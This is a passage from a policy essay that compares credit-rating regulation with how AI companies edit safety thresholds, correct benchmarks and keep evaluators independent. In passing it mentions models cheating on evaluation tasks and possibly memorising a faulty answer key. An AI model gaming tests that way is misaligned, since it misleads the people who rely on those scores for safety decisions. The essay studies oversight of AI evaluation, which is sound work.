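The company still judges its own edits. Anthropic gave two different accounts of how substantive its April 2026 edit was. Both may be sincere, but because the standard is undefined, either could determine whether a notice is due.

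The EU Code's rule of recording every update removes this discretion, but it could make an important edit hard to find among trivial ones. A better rule would require the company to record every edit in one line of a public log and write a full notice for any edit that could change a result or a safeguard. If the company wrongly treated an edit as minor, outsiders could still find it in the log and object.

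Companies that revise their criteria often can fairly complain that full notices take time. Most of the work is in producing results under both versions, and the amount varies widely. If an edit changes only weights, an answer key or a threshold, the company can re-mark saved answers with almost no work and without the noise of running the model again. If the edit changes the tasks, the company has to run both sets on the same model. Tests that need human experts could take weeks, so for these it seems reasonable to require results only for pending models and let the company explain why it did not test older ones.

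An AI company would have to write far fewer disclosures than a credit rating agency does. If it edited its safety framework four times a year, it would write four notices. Even a small agency such as KBRA assigned about 3,200 ratings a year between 2011 and 2025, and almost every new rating now needs a 15-item form.

### Notice before or after the change

SB 53 allows a developer to publish a change up to 30 days after making it. A company that narrowed its security standard on 14 May and released a model on 22 May, as Anthropic did in 2025, would have until 13 June, three weeks after the release, to publish the new standard.

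The Act can be read more strictly. It requires a developer to publish its framework and comply with it. If the framework it must comply with is the published version, a company can't release a model under new text until it has published that text. But the Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", without requiring that they already be public, so a company could argue that it only has to follow its latest internal version. New York's wording is the same.

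Advance notice also has drawbacks. When banks knew in 2006 that S&P was about to tighten its criteria, some may have put poor loans into deals before the deadline. An AI company could hurry a model out before a stricter threshold took effect. A mandatory wait would also delay urgent improvements to the criteria. If staff discover that a model can help with a dangerous kind of attack, they should be able to lower the threshold the same day.

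Tying the notice to the release solves most of this. The company could change its criteria whenever it liked, but it could not release a model, or use it widely inside the company, under looser criteria until it had published the notice. Stricter criteria could take effect immediately, with the notice to follow. When it was unclear whether a change loosened or tightened the criteria, as with several of Anthropic's edits, the company would have to publish first if the change meant that any pending model needed fewer safeguards. The EU Code already has a similar rule for models. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated risk report must finish the report before making the changed model available.

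If a rule only requires a company to publish changes to its criteria before releasing a model, the company could comply by publishing an hour before release, which would give nobody time to respond. A minimum notice period of a week or two would help, though companies will resist even that in a market where several of them release models every month. How long outsiders should have, and whether anyone must answer their comments, depends on the purpose of the notice. A short period is enough to put the facts on record before the company acts, but not for a proper review.

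### Whether interpretations count

The AI rules apply to changes in a framework's text, but a company can also change what its framework requires by reinterpreting the text. OpenAI did this in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by choosing a narrow reading of its own rule. It is at best unclear whether such a reading is a "modification" under SB 53. The Act forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a statement based on a plausible reading of an ambiguous sentence will often qualify.

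The rating rules do slightly better because they name what an agency might change. The SEC's rule includes quantitative inputs and the EU's includes key rating assumptions, so adopting a new number probably counts as a change, whatever the agency's staff call it. A similar list for AI would include the test conditions, the software around the model, the grader and the meaning of any term that determines whether a safeguard applies.

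Requiring companies to publish every interpretation would be unworkable, because staff interpret criteria each time they use them. S&P's senior criteria officers understood its guidelines to exempt one-off interpretations. That exemption makes some sense for an agency that rates hundreds of deals, where one unusual case affects one set of bonds, but much less for an AI company, where a one-off interpretation for a single model may affect hundreds of millions of users.

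Whether an AI company must log its interpretation of a criterion should depend more on the consequences of that interpretation than on how often the company uses it. If a model would need a safeguard under one reasonable interpretation but not another, then before releasing the model the company should log the interpretation it chose, its reason and the alternative it rejected. Few decisions a year would meet this test. Such a log would have let people arguing about GPT-5.3-Codex check whether OpenAI had settled on its interpretation before the release or only after the complaint.

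## Who reviews and approves a change before it takes effect

According to Grimes, S&P's commercial mortgage analysts adopted the blended constant in December 2010 after one meeting with one criteria officer. A duty to disclose the change would not have required anyone else to review it. US law now requires a rating agency's board to approve its methodologies, and EU law adds internal reviewers and a public consultation. AI companies have written their own procedures for approving changes to their safety frameworks.

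### What the law requires of rating agencies

In the US, Rule 17g-8 (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.17g–8 Policies, procedures, and internal controls*, 2020) requires a rating agency to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that its board, or a similar body, approves its methodologies, including the data and models in them. The procedures must also ensure that staff follow the agency's own policies when they develop or modify a methodology.

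Because a rating agency has a duty to follow its own policies, breaking one of them may also break the law. But this duty constrains the agency only as much as the policies do. S&P's guidelines in 2010 let a criteria officer decide what counted as an interpretation, so analysts who had that officer's agreement could say that they had followed the policy.

The rule's requirements for independent review and public consultation are weaker. An agency "must take into consideration" controls of both kinds when it designs its internal procedures, but it can decide against them. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2018) estimates that an agency spends an average of about 50 hours a year reviewing, updating and enforcing its policies on methodologies. The average includes some very small agencies, but it still leaves little time for enforcement.

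The EU makes more of this compulsory. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises rating agencies there, and its online rulebook includes the annex that sets out how they must be organised. Every agency must have a review function, a group that periodically examines its methodologies and any significant changes to them. The group must be independent of the business lines that produce ratings, and it reports to the board.

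At least a third of the board, and no fewer than two people, must be independent. Each independent member serves a single term of up to five years. Their pay can't depend on the agency's business performance, and the agency can dismiss them only for misconduct or poor work. One of their tasks is to monitor how the agency develops its methodologies, although the annex gives them no veto. If the agency rates bonds backed by pools of assets, at least one independent member must have senior experience in that market.

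ESMA's *Guidelines on Internal Controls* (2026), which have applied since 1 October, add that the people who develop a methodology should not be solely responsible for approving it. This wording still allows a developer to be one of several approvers.

Before a material change, an EU agency must also consult the public for a month. Article 8, in the version on ESMA's website, requires it to publish the responses afterwards, except those whose senders ask for confidentiality. ESMA's *Article 8(5a) and Article 14(3)* (2023) lists examples of material changes, including changes to key assumptions or variables and changes that affect a significant number of ratings. S&P's switch of loan constants would have fitted both descriptions. But the agency still decides whether a change is material. CI Ratings (2026), a smaller agency, has adopted a procedure that repeats the regulation's wording almost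 exactly and does not define "material" further.

The agency notifies ESMA when it publishes the proposal, and again if the comments lead to changes. But Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) forbids ESMA and other public authorities from interfering with the content of a methodology. ESMA can therefore learn of a bad proposal a month before it takes effect but cannot reject it. It can still check that the agency followed the procedure, tested its methodology against past defaults and had a process for using the results.

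### The five steps at S&P

S&P had its own approval chain before the US rule existed. After the financial crisis, it separated the people who rated bonds from the people in charge of criteria. Grimes describes this arrangement in the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017). Analysts of new commercial mortgage bonds reported through Duka to the head of structured finance. The criteria officer for those bonds reported through Parisi to Adelson, the chief credit officer. A group under Adelson checked the models, and a quality group under another executive checked whether analysts followed the criteria.

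Under S&P's guidelines from September 2010, a change went through five steps: initiation, research, approval, dissemination and periodic review. When an analyst raised a problem, the criteria officer decided whether to pursue it and appointed a "criteria champion" to steer the work. The approval decision went up to the chief credit officer or a body called the Analytics Policy Board under certain conditions, such as a loosening of assumptions or a serious risk to S&P's reputation. On paper, S&P already gave looser criteria more scrutiny than tighter ones.

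The blended constant loosened an assumption for nearly every new deal, but it never went to Adelson for approval. It was exempt from all five steps because it was treated as an interpretation. The same officer decided what counted as an interpretation and was responsible for escalating difficult cases. Adelson conceded that if a criteria officer saw no risk to S&P's reputation, the discussion "would stop with him."

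A vacancy weakened the review process further. From August to mid-December 2010, Parisi filled in as criteria officer for commercial mortgages while keeping his own job as that officer's superior. Under the guidelines, appeals went first to the criteria officer, though Adelson thought they should go to the officer's superior. Parisi held both jobs during those months, so appeals would have gone to him either way.

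The model reviewers had a chance to catch the switch. In November 2010 one of them sent the analysts a draft report and asked for corrections. Three days after the meeting with Parisi, the analysts replied that the group "may use an alternate debt constant in certain circumstances". Henschke, who had drafted part of the reply, testified that he had been vague in case the group wanted to change the language later. The reviewers were independent of the analysts but relied on them to explain what the model did. In April 2011 another analyst told the new criteria officer plainly that the group was using a 50/50 blend, and the officer wrote back "thanks".

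### How AI companies approve edits

Changes to Anthropic's safety policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, with no minimum wait and no duty to consult the public. The procedure is the same whether the change tightens a threshold, loosens one or corrects a typing error.

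Because the board has the final say, this arrangement would satisfy ESMA's principle that authors should not be the only approvers. But the two people who propose changes also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, so they have a reason to propose an edit when a rule is about to delay a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer's job also includes making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which creates the same gap as in S&P's process. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and any report about the officer goes to at least one board member. But reporting can catch a wrong interpretation only if an employee hears of it and thinks it is wrong.

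The trust has more power over some individual decisions than over the rules. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. To edit the policy itself, Anthropic only has to consult the trust. This seems the wrong way round for an edit as large as the February 2026 rewrite, because an edit that large affects many later decisions.

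At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. A committee of the board can review the decision and the full board can reverse it, but neither has to approve it beforehand.

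OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. A member who resisted an edit that the chief executive wanted could lose their seat within the year. Members may well speak their minds anyway, but an independent director of an EU rating agency has much better protection.

Less is public about who approves changes to training criteria. Staff from several departments approve OpenAI's Model Spec, but the company's rubrics and reward weights are separate from that document. For models that reach its High threshold, OpenAI's framework requires a formal process for authorising, testing and recording changes to the company's systems, and several people must review any change to critical infrastructure. This is a security control, and the framework does not specify whether it covers a new reward weight. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development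 logs for training processes or data that conflict with Claude's constitution. That could expose a bad edit after someone had made it, but it isn't an approval step.

### Boards and technical knowledge

A company director can't easily tell whether a loan constant of 8.25 percent is right, or whether 60 hacking tasks are as hard as the 80 they replace. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. One reason it gave was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

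Specialists can judge such details, but even independent specialists can be wrong. S&P's criteria committee chose the Table 1 constants without recording any data to support them, and the analysts who wanted to abandon the constants had a serious argument.

It seems sensible for specialists who have no part in the release to examine the technical case and compare results under the old and new criteria. The board would then decide, knowing who requested the change, which release depends on it and how the results differ. Directors are well placed to ask why a test was judged unsuitable four days after a model failed it. The EU requires a director with market experience, and the equivalent here would be a director who has designed AI evaluations.

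### Consultation and capture

Public comments can bring in knowledge that a company lacks, but most come from the people with the most at stake individually. Suppose a stricter rating criterion would cost five banks $10 million each and save 5,000 investors $20,000 each. Together the investors would gain $100 million, twice what the banks would lose. Yet each bank has good reason to pay a lawyer for a long submission, and few investors would spend a day writing one. An agency that decided by counting comments would drop the criterion. Hostile comments like those on S&P's 2009 proposal are therefore weak evidence that a criterion is too strict, although the arguments in them may be good.

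This danger is smaller for an AI company's own capability thresholds. The company both writes the thresholds and is judged by them, so its interests are already fully represented, and a consultation would mostly add people who otherwise have no say. Rivals might ask for burdensome rules, but the company doesn't have to accept them. Public benchmarks are closer to finance, because the most eager commenters would be developers whose models are ranked.

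### Why looser edits should wait longer

The EU requires a month of consultation whether a change makes a methodology tighter or looser. Article 8 has no exception for emergencies, though separate rules cover errors. An agency that decides its assumptions are too optimistic must therefore consult for a month before it replaces them. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a fast track through the Safety Advisory Group for a risk that develops suddenly.

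A simple calculation shows why the direction of an edit matters. Suppose a review delays an edit by T weeks, at a cost of D per week. The edit has a probability m of being a mistake, the review would catch a mistake with probability r, and an uncaught mistake would do expected harm H. The review is worth its cost if

m × r × H > D × T.

Suppose a looser threshold has a 10 percent chance of being a mistake, and a review that catches half of all mistakes would delay a product earning $20 million a week by two weeks. The delay costs $40 million, so the review is worthwhile if H, the expected harm from a mistaken change, is above $800 million. Raising the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 0.8 percentage points would add that much expected harm. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of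 dollars in damage.

Tightening a threshold by mistake adds some unnecessary safeguards until someone removes them, so H is fairly small. Delay leaves the danger in place, so D may be large. By the same formula, it is then better to tighten first and review afterwards.

Rules that are easy to tighten and hard to loosen may only get stricter. Staff who know this may also hesitate to tighten a threshold on early evidence, because they could not easily undo it. A time limit would solve much of this problem. An emergency tightening could lapse after 90 days unless the board confirmed it, and the return to the earlier text would not count as a loosening.

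### Edits while a model is waiting

A company is most tempted to loosen a criterion when a model is about to fail it, so it might forbid all loosening while any model is pending. Such a ban would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. But a company that releases a model every month and tests each one for two months always has a model pending, so under this ban it could never loosen a criterion, even a bad one.

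A better rule would be to judge each model by the criteria in force before the company saw that model's first test results. The company could still loosen a threshold, but only for later models. Some temptation would remain, because developers can roughly forecast how well a model will do and could loosen the threshold just before testing starts. Changes that loosen the criteria therefore need review even when no model is pending.

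These choices lead to the following procedure for danger thresholds and the tests behind them.

| Edit | Who must agree | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot change any result | The officer in charge | At once |
| Tighter | The officer in charge | At once, but it lapses after 90 days unless the board confirms it |
| Looser | Specialists outside the release team, then the board | After a month for public comment, and only for models not yet tested |
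| Looser, and needed for a pending model because the old criterion is faulty or incomplete | The same people, and a majority of the board's independent members | After public notice, with a sound replacement in place |

An interpretation would go in the row that matches its effect. At S&P, one officer could classify a change and so decide how much review it got. Under this proposal, any specialist reviewer could move an edit to a stricter row, but at least two people would have to agree to move it to an easier one.

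### An edit in both directions

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a hard case for this procedure. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026, after the February rewrite and a further edit, it has covered models that could replace a scarce specialist for a much smaller team. Three invented models show what would change if a company went from the first wording to the second in a single edit.

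| What the model can do | Crosses the old threshold? | Crosses the new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up a state programme, but can't replace a leading specialist | Yes | No |
| Gives a small team expertise that state programmes already have | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

People could argue indefinitely about whether this edit is looser overall, because the answer depends on which models the company builds next. The company can avoid the argument by splitting the edit. Let O be the set of models that cross the old threshold and N the set that cross the new one. The company can immediately apply its safeguards to every model in

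O ∪ N,

meaning any model that crosses either threshold. No model loses protection, so this is a tightening. Dropping the old threshold later is purely a loosening, and it affects only the models in O that are not in N. The reviewers then have a much narrower question, which is whether a model that speeds up a state programme without replacing a specialist can do without the safeguards.

The drawbacks of splitting an edit are that the company has to run both sets of tests for a while and that a faulty test stays in use longer. In the earlier example of the 80 hacking tasks, Model B would have kept its stronger safeguards until the company found replacements for the leaked tasks.

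A more awkward case is the gap in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Adding a list of demanding safeguards would have made the framework look stricter but loosened it for a pending model, whose development could then continue. If the list applied only to later models, the pending one could never resume development. Such a change therefore belongs in the last row of the procedure, where people with no part in the release have to agree that the list is adequate. OpenAI released Astra before it had finished the new text, so it settled the standard for a Critical model in a release decision.

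Training criteria don't fit the procedure well, because a change to a reward is usually neither looser nor stricter than what it replaces. For example, giving user approval more weight makes a model more agreeable and perhaps less candid, and a developer can't satisfy both the old and new weights by applying the stricter of the two. Reviewers would also have to approve the change before training for their approval to be of much use. Expert testers raised their doubts about GPT-4o in April 2025 after OpenAI had already trained the model.

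## How errors are corrected and past results re-scored

Reviewing changes before they take effect won't catch every mistake, and people may rely on the results for months before anyone notices. In January 2007 a Moody's analyst found such a mistake in the agency's model for rating constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which are leveraged bets on corporate credit.

### The Moody's coding error

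A CPDO sells notes to investors and then sells insurance against defaults by the companies in a credit index, covering a larger sum than the investors put in. Every six months it replaces the insurance contracts with new ones, gaining or losing money depending on how the price of the insurance has moved. The notes promised two percentage points more than a nearly risk-free interest rate, yet Moody's rated the first of them Aaa in September 2006. By the end of the year, Moody's had rated notes from twelve CPDOs.

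The analyst was trying to find out why an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's. The cause was a coding error at Moody's. The SEC (2010) reported that the error had raised the results of Moody's model by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve CPDOs, which had sold just under $1 billion of notes. Three notches is the distance from Aaa to Aa3.

Moody's corrected the code on 12 February 2007 but left the existing ratings unchanged. A committee of senior staff in France and Britain had to decide whether to change them. One member had written in January that he would rather accept milder assumptions than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug." On 27 April the committee voted not to downgrade the notes. Because the notes were performing well, members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about bad publicity,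 investors who had relied on the original ratings, and confirming a competitor's criticism of Moody's CPDO ratings.

The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008. It cited market conditions and did not mention the error, which became public only when the *Financial Times* reported it that May. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers.

The SEC was unsure that US law applied, because the committee had met in Europe and European banks had arranged the notes and marketed them there. It published its report as a warning instead of bringing a fraud case, and pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act had just extended the SEC's reach to foreign conduct with a foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States. The SEC also found that the committee had broken Moody's own principles, which forbade staff to hold back a rating action because of its effect on Moody's. Moody's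 had included those principles in its application to register with the SEC, and the executive who certified the application didn't know what the committee had done.

### Rules on errors and old ratings

Rule 17g-8 in the Code of Federal Regulations now requires an agency to have procedures for promptly publishing a notice of any significant error that "may result in a change to current credit ratings". The word "may" means that the agency has to publish the notice before it has worked out the new ratings. Such a notice would have removed the committee's main difficulty in 2007, because the published error would have been enough to explain a downgrade.

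The same rule also requires an agency's procedures to ensure that it applies a material change to all current and future ratings "to which the changed procedures or methodologies apply". In 2006, both S&P and Moody's applied stricter mortgage requirements to new bonds but not to older ones. The rule would make that harder to defend but might not forbid it, because an agency with one methodology for rating new bonds and another for monitoring old ones could argue that it had changed only the first.

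Under Article 8 of the EU rules, as published by ESMA, an agency that changes a methodology must place the affected ratings under observation, review them within six months, and re-rate any that the change affects. An agency that discovers an error must also immediately notify ESMA and the affected issuers, correct the error, and publish it if it affects ratings. Had the six-month deadline applied from the day Moody's corrected its code, the review would have been due by 12 August 2007, five months before the downgrades began.

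However, an EU agency has to re-rate only if the "overall combined effect of the changes" alters a rating. Suppose correcting an error lowers a rating by two notches, and a milder assumption adopted at the same time raises it by two. The rating stays where it was, so the agency doesn't have to re-rate. The Moody's committee member had suggested roughly this. An agency could prevent the second change from hiding the effect of the correction by publishing that effect before it changes anything else.

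US law has a separate remedy for ratings that a conflict of interest may have distorted. If an analyst leaves to work for an issuer or bank whose bonds the analyst helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must carry out a look-back review. If it finds that a conflict influenced the rating, it must promptly revise or reaffirm the rating. If it hasn't done so within 15 days of the discovery, it must put the rating on watch and give the conflict as the reason, so it can't blame the market as Moody's did in 2008. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule for staff who join a developer whose model they helped to test. But a look-back review starts from individual ratings, so it could miss someone who had written lenient criteria without rating any of the new employer's bonds.

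### What a correction does to a score

Suppose a benchmark's owner finds that 30 of its 300 questions are faulty and removes them. Model A had answered 210 of the 300 correctly, including 3 of the faulty ones.

| Model | Original test | Faulty questions marked right | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 of 300, or 70% | 3 of 30 | 207 of 270, or 77% |
| B | 213 of 300, or 71% | 15 of 30 | 198 of 270, or 73% |
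| C, released later | not tested | not tested | 221 of 270, or 82% |

If a model had R right answers out of N, and r of them were among the n questions removed, its new score is

(R − r) / (N − n).

Removing questions raises a model's score whenever the model did worse on them than on the whole test. Both A and B gain, but A overtakes B because B had matched the faulty answer key far more often. B may have been lucky or may have memorised the key during training.

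Running both versions of the test on the same model also lets readers compare old scores with new ones. C's 82 percent is 12 points higher than A's original 70, but A scores 77 on the corrected test, so only about five of those points come from C being a better model. The other seven come from the correction. The comparison is less reliable for retired models that nobody can test again. If one scored 60 percent on the original test, it would probably have gained too, but A gained seven points and B only two, so its corrected score could be anywhere in the 60s.

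### The FrontierMath revision

How much a correction costs depends on where the error is. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two errors that Epoch found in January 2026 in the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark. One was in the grading program, so Epoch could regrade the models' saved solutions. The other was in the wording of a problem, so models needed to attempt the corrected version. Epoch gave it only to models that had scored above 10 percent on that tier, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. This saved money, but weaker models had no chance to gain the point, which was worth about 2 percent of the score.

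Epoch found much larger flaws that spring. On 11 May it posted a notice on the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch said it would publish corrected scores after human review. No law required the notice, which came a month before the new results, but it did what Rule 17g-8 requires of a rating agency.

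Epoch released the second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent of the original 350. As in Humanity's Last Exam, wrong official answers limited the score a model could get by answering correctly. That limit was 58 percent if every error had made the official answer wrong, and probably higher, since an error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

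Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the models' ranking stayed similar and that scores were "higher across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 percent on the three easier tiers and 88 percent on the hardest. The newsletter did not give any model's score on both versions, so readers could not tell how much of the increase came from better problems and how much from better models.

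### METR's re-estimated time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision in January that enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. It published old and new estimates side by side, including these:

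| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

All of these changes were within METR's very wide margins of error, except that the new figure for the later GPT-4 fell just below the old range. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. METR thought that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, but that the enlarged set was still an improvement.

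METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it ran the old tasks in both programs to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. With both the new software and the new tasks, its horizon was 320 minutes. The software seems to have lowered the estimate slightly and the tasks seem to have raised it, although the differences are small enough to be noise. A comparison like this would have helped S&P's investors in 2011, when a stricter constant and a higher cash flow made each other's effects hard to see.

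In March METR corrected a mistake in its own statistics. It estimates the probability that a model completes a task with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program had included a penalty that made β too small, so the curves were too flat. The strongest models had few tasks long enough to defeat them, and a flatter curve took longer to fall to 50 percent. METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Like the Moody's error, this one had flattered the subjects, but METR announced its correction and explained it in detail, along with other analysis choices that could also move the results.

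Those choices can matter more than the mistake itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours on all the tasks and just over 7 hours on only the tasks METR had kept private. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 8 hours, the model would have crossed it by one reasonable method but not the other.

METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can re-score its results too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. By that analysis, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent,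 while doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The trend is therefore more robust than any single horizon, but thresholds usually depend on the level a model has reached.

### Models that nobody can test again

METR re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Of the others, some were no longer publicly available, the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

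Testing a model again is also slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious results for cheating. In May 2026, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. With tests becoming outdated this fast, an evaluator that re-ran every old model after each revision would have little time to test new ones. Re-running a few models from different points on the scale is enough to connect two versions, as long as someone keeps those models available.

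Developers have less excuse for not retesting earlier models when they change their own danger thresholds. A developer can keep a model's weights after withdrawing the model from sale, and the developer has the most to learn from testing it again.

### When a deployed model should be reassessed

Correcting a score is more serious for a safety test than for an ordinary benchmark, because it may show that a company released a model without safeguards it needed. Suppose the 300-question benchmark had tested for a dangerous ability, and a score of 75 percent or higher required stronger safeguards. The developer would have released Model A without them because it scored 70 percent, then later found that the correct score was 77 percent.

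The company can't undo what users have already done with the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can still add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, much as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. If it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A mistaken pass is more serious in that case, so the company should check the test more thoroughly before publishing the weights.

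The EU's treatment of old ratings is a reasonable starting point for models still in use. A developer should reassess a model if a correction or a stricter threshold could mean that the model needs safeguards it doesn't have. The reason for the change matters little, because the model is equally dangerous whether the company found a mistake or learned that the danger begins at a lower level of ability. Anthropic's May 2026 threshold for novel weapons covers some models that the previous wording did not, so this rule would have required Anthropic to check the models it was already offering. A looser threshold would create no such duty, and a company that wanted to remove safeguards from a deployed model would need the same review as for any other loosening.

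Developers could object that this would discourage them from tightening thresholds, since they would have to run new tests each time. But the burden should usually be modest, because a model that already has the stronger safeguards needs no new test, and developers can re-score saved answers for many others. They would have to run new tests only where the questions had changed or the result was close to the threshold.

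Model A is such a case. Its corrected score of 77 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so we can't be sure its true score is above the 75 percent line. An EU rating agency would place the rating under observation, but for a dangerous ability it seems better to apply the stronger safeguards at once and remove them if a new test clears the model. Six months would be too long to wait for that test, because millions of people could be using the model in the meantime. METR's experience suggests that a month is usually enough, though tests that depend on human experts may take longer.

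The harder problem is getting companies to look for errors that would count against them. The Moody's analyst found the CPDO error only because a bank's model disagreed with the agency's. Developers, like the S&P analysts with their cash-flow model, have the most reason to look for errors after an unwelcome result. Reviewing the whole test on a fixed schedule would correct some of this bias. Regulators could also punish concealment much more heavily than the original mistake. The SEC did this in effect when it gave S&P a smaller penalty because the agency had reported its own workarounds in residential mortgage ratings.

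## Who pays the evaluators and who sets their criteria

An outside evaluator should find it easier than the developer would to report errors that made the developer's model look better, as long as the developer can't punish the evaluator for it. Whether the developer can do that depends on who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, and who controls its criteria. An evaluator can be independent in one of these respects but not the others. Bond issuers choose and pay their rating agency but don't write its methodology. American drug companies pay fees toward a government agency's review of their clinical trials, but the agency decides whether the drug is safe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for AI.

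### What rating law did about each

The SEC dealt most directly with who controls the criteria. Bush recounts that in 2008 its staff found that some agencies let key people in the rating process join discussions of fees, against the agencies' own policies. Rule 17g-5, which the SEC tightened in 2014, forbids an agency to issue a rating if anyone who helps determine it, or who develops or approves its methodology, also takes part in sales or marketing or is influenced by sales considerations. The SEC can exempt small agencies.

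The wording about influence matters more than the ban on doing two jobs, because the manager who set the goals for E3, S&P's CDO model, didn't need a sales job to want higher ratings. That wording is also much harder to enforce. In its separate case against Barbara Duka, who ran S&P's ratings of new commercial mortgage bonds, the SEC never established whether lost deals had led her to change the loan constant.

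In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers of asset-backed bonds from choosing which agency gave a bond its first rating. A board would have assigned the agency, and the issuer would still have paid. In the final Dodd-Frank Act, Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea, then set up an assignment system if it judged one appropriate. Bush wrote in 2022 that the SEC had shown little intention of adopting Franken's model.

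If a board assigns deals to rating agencies at random, an agency can't win more business with a lenient methodology, but it can't win more with a good one either. The board could send more deals to the most accurate agencies, but it would need years of default data to identify them.

The EU let issuers keep choosing their rating agencies but limited how long they could use the same one for re-securitisations, which are bonds backed by other asset-backed bonds, like many of the CDOs that failed. An agency may rate new re-securitisations from the same originator for at most four years. It must then wait as long as the contract lasted, up to four years, before rating new ones from that originator again. Small agencies are exempt. Bush would extend rotation to all asset-backed bonds. An agency that is about to lose a client anyway has less reason to please it, and the next agency may notice what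 the first one overlooked. But the next agency also has a reason to please the client, because it wants the contract.

The EU also makes issuers of asset-backed bonds hire two agencies. This probably won't help much, because most CDO bonds already carried two or three ratings before 2008.

### Does payment by issuers make ratings worse?

Neither the US nor the EU stopped issuers from paying for their ratings, and the evidence on whether they should have is mixed. Huang, Kraft and Wang compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, in 177 cases of accounting fraud from 1999 to 2018 at companies that both agencies rated. S&P's downgrades began up to a year before the fraud came to light, while Egan-Jones's began about six months before. On average, S&P's first negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's.

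The researchers also added each agency's negative actions to a statistical model for detecting fraud. Without these actions, the model classified only 54 percent of companies correctly. Adding S&P's actions improved accuracy by 2.5 percent and reduced both false alarms and missed frauds. Adding Egan-Jones's actions improved accuracy by about 1 percent, but the model missed slightly more frauds.

Huang and Wang attribute the difference to access to information. Companies that hire S&P show its analysts confidential budgets, forecasts and loan agreements, and the analysts visit the companies and question their executives. Egan-Jones relies largely on public information. Huang and Wang say an exemption from US rules against selective disclosure is part of the reason. According to Bush, the SEC removed that exemption in 2010, but companies can still share such information under a confidentiality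 agreement.

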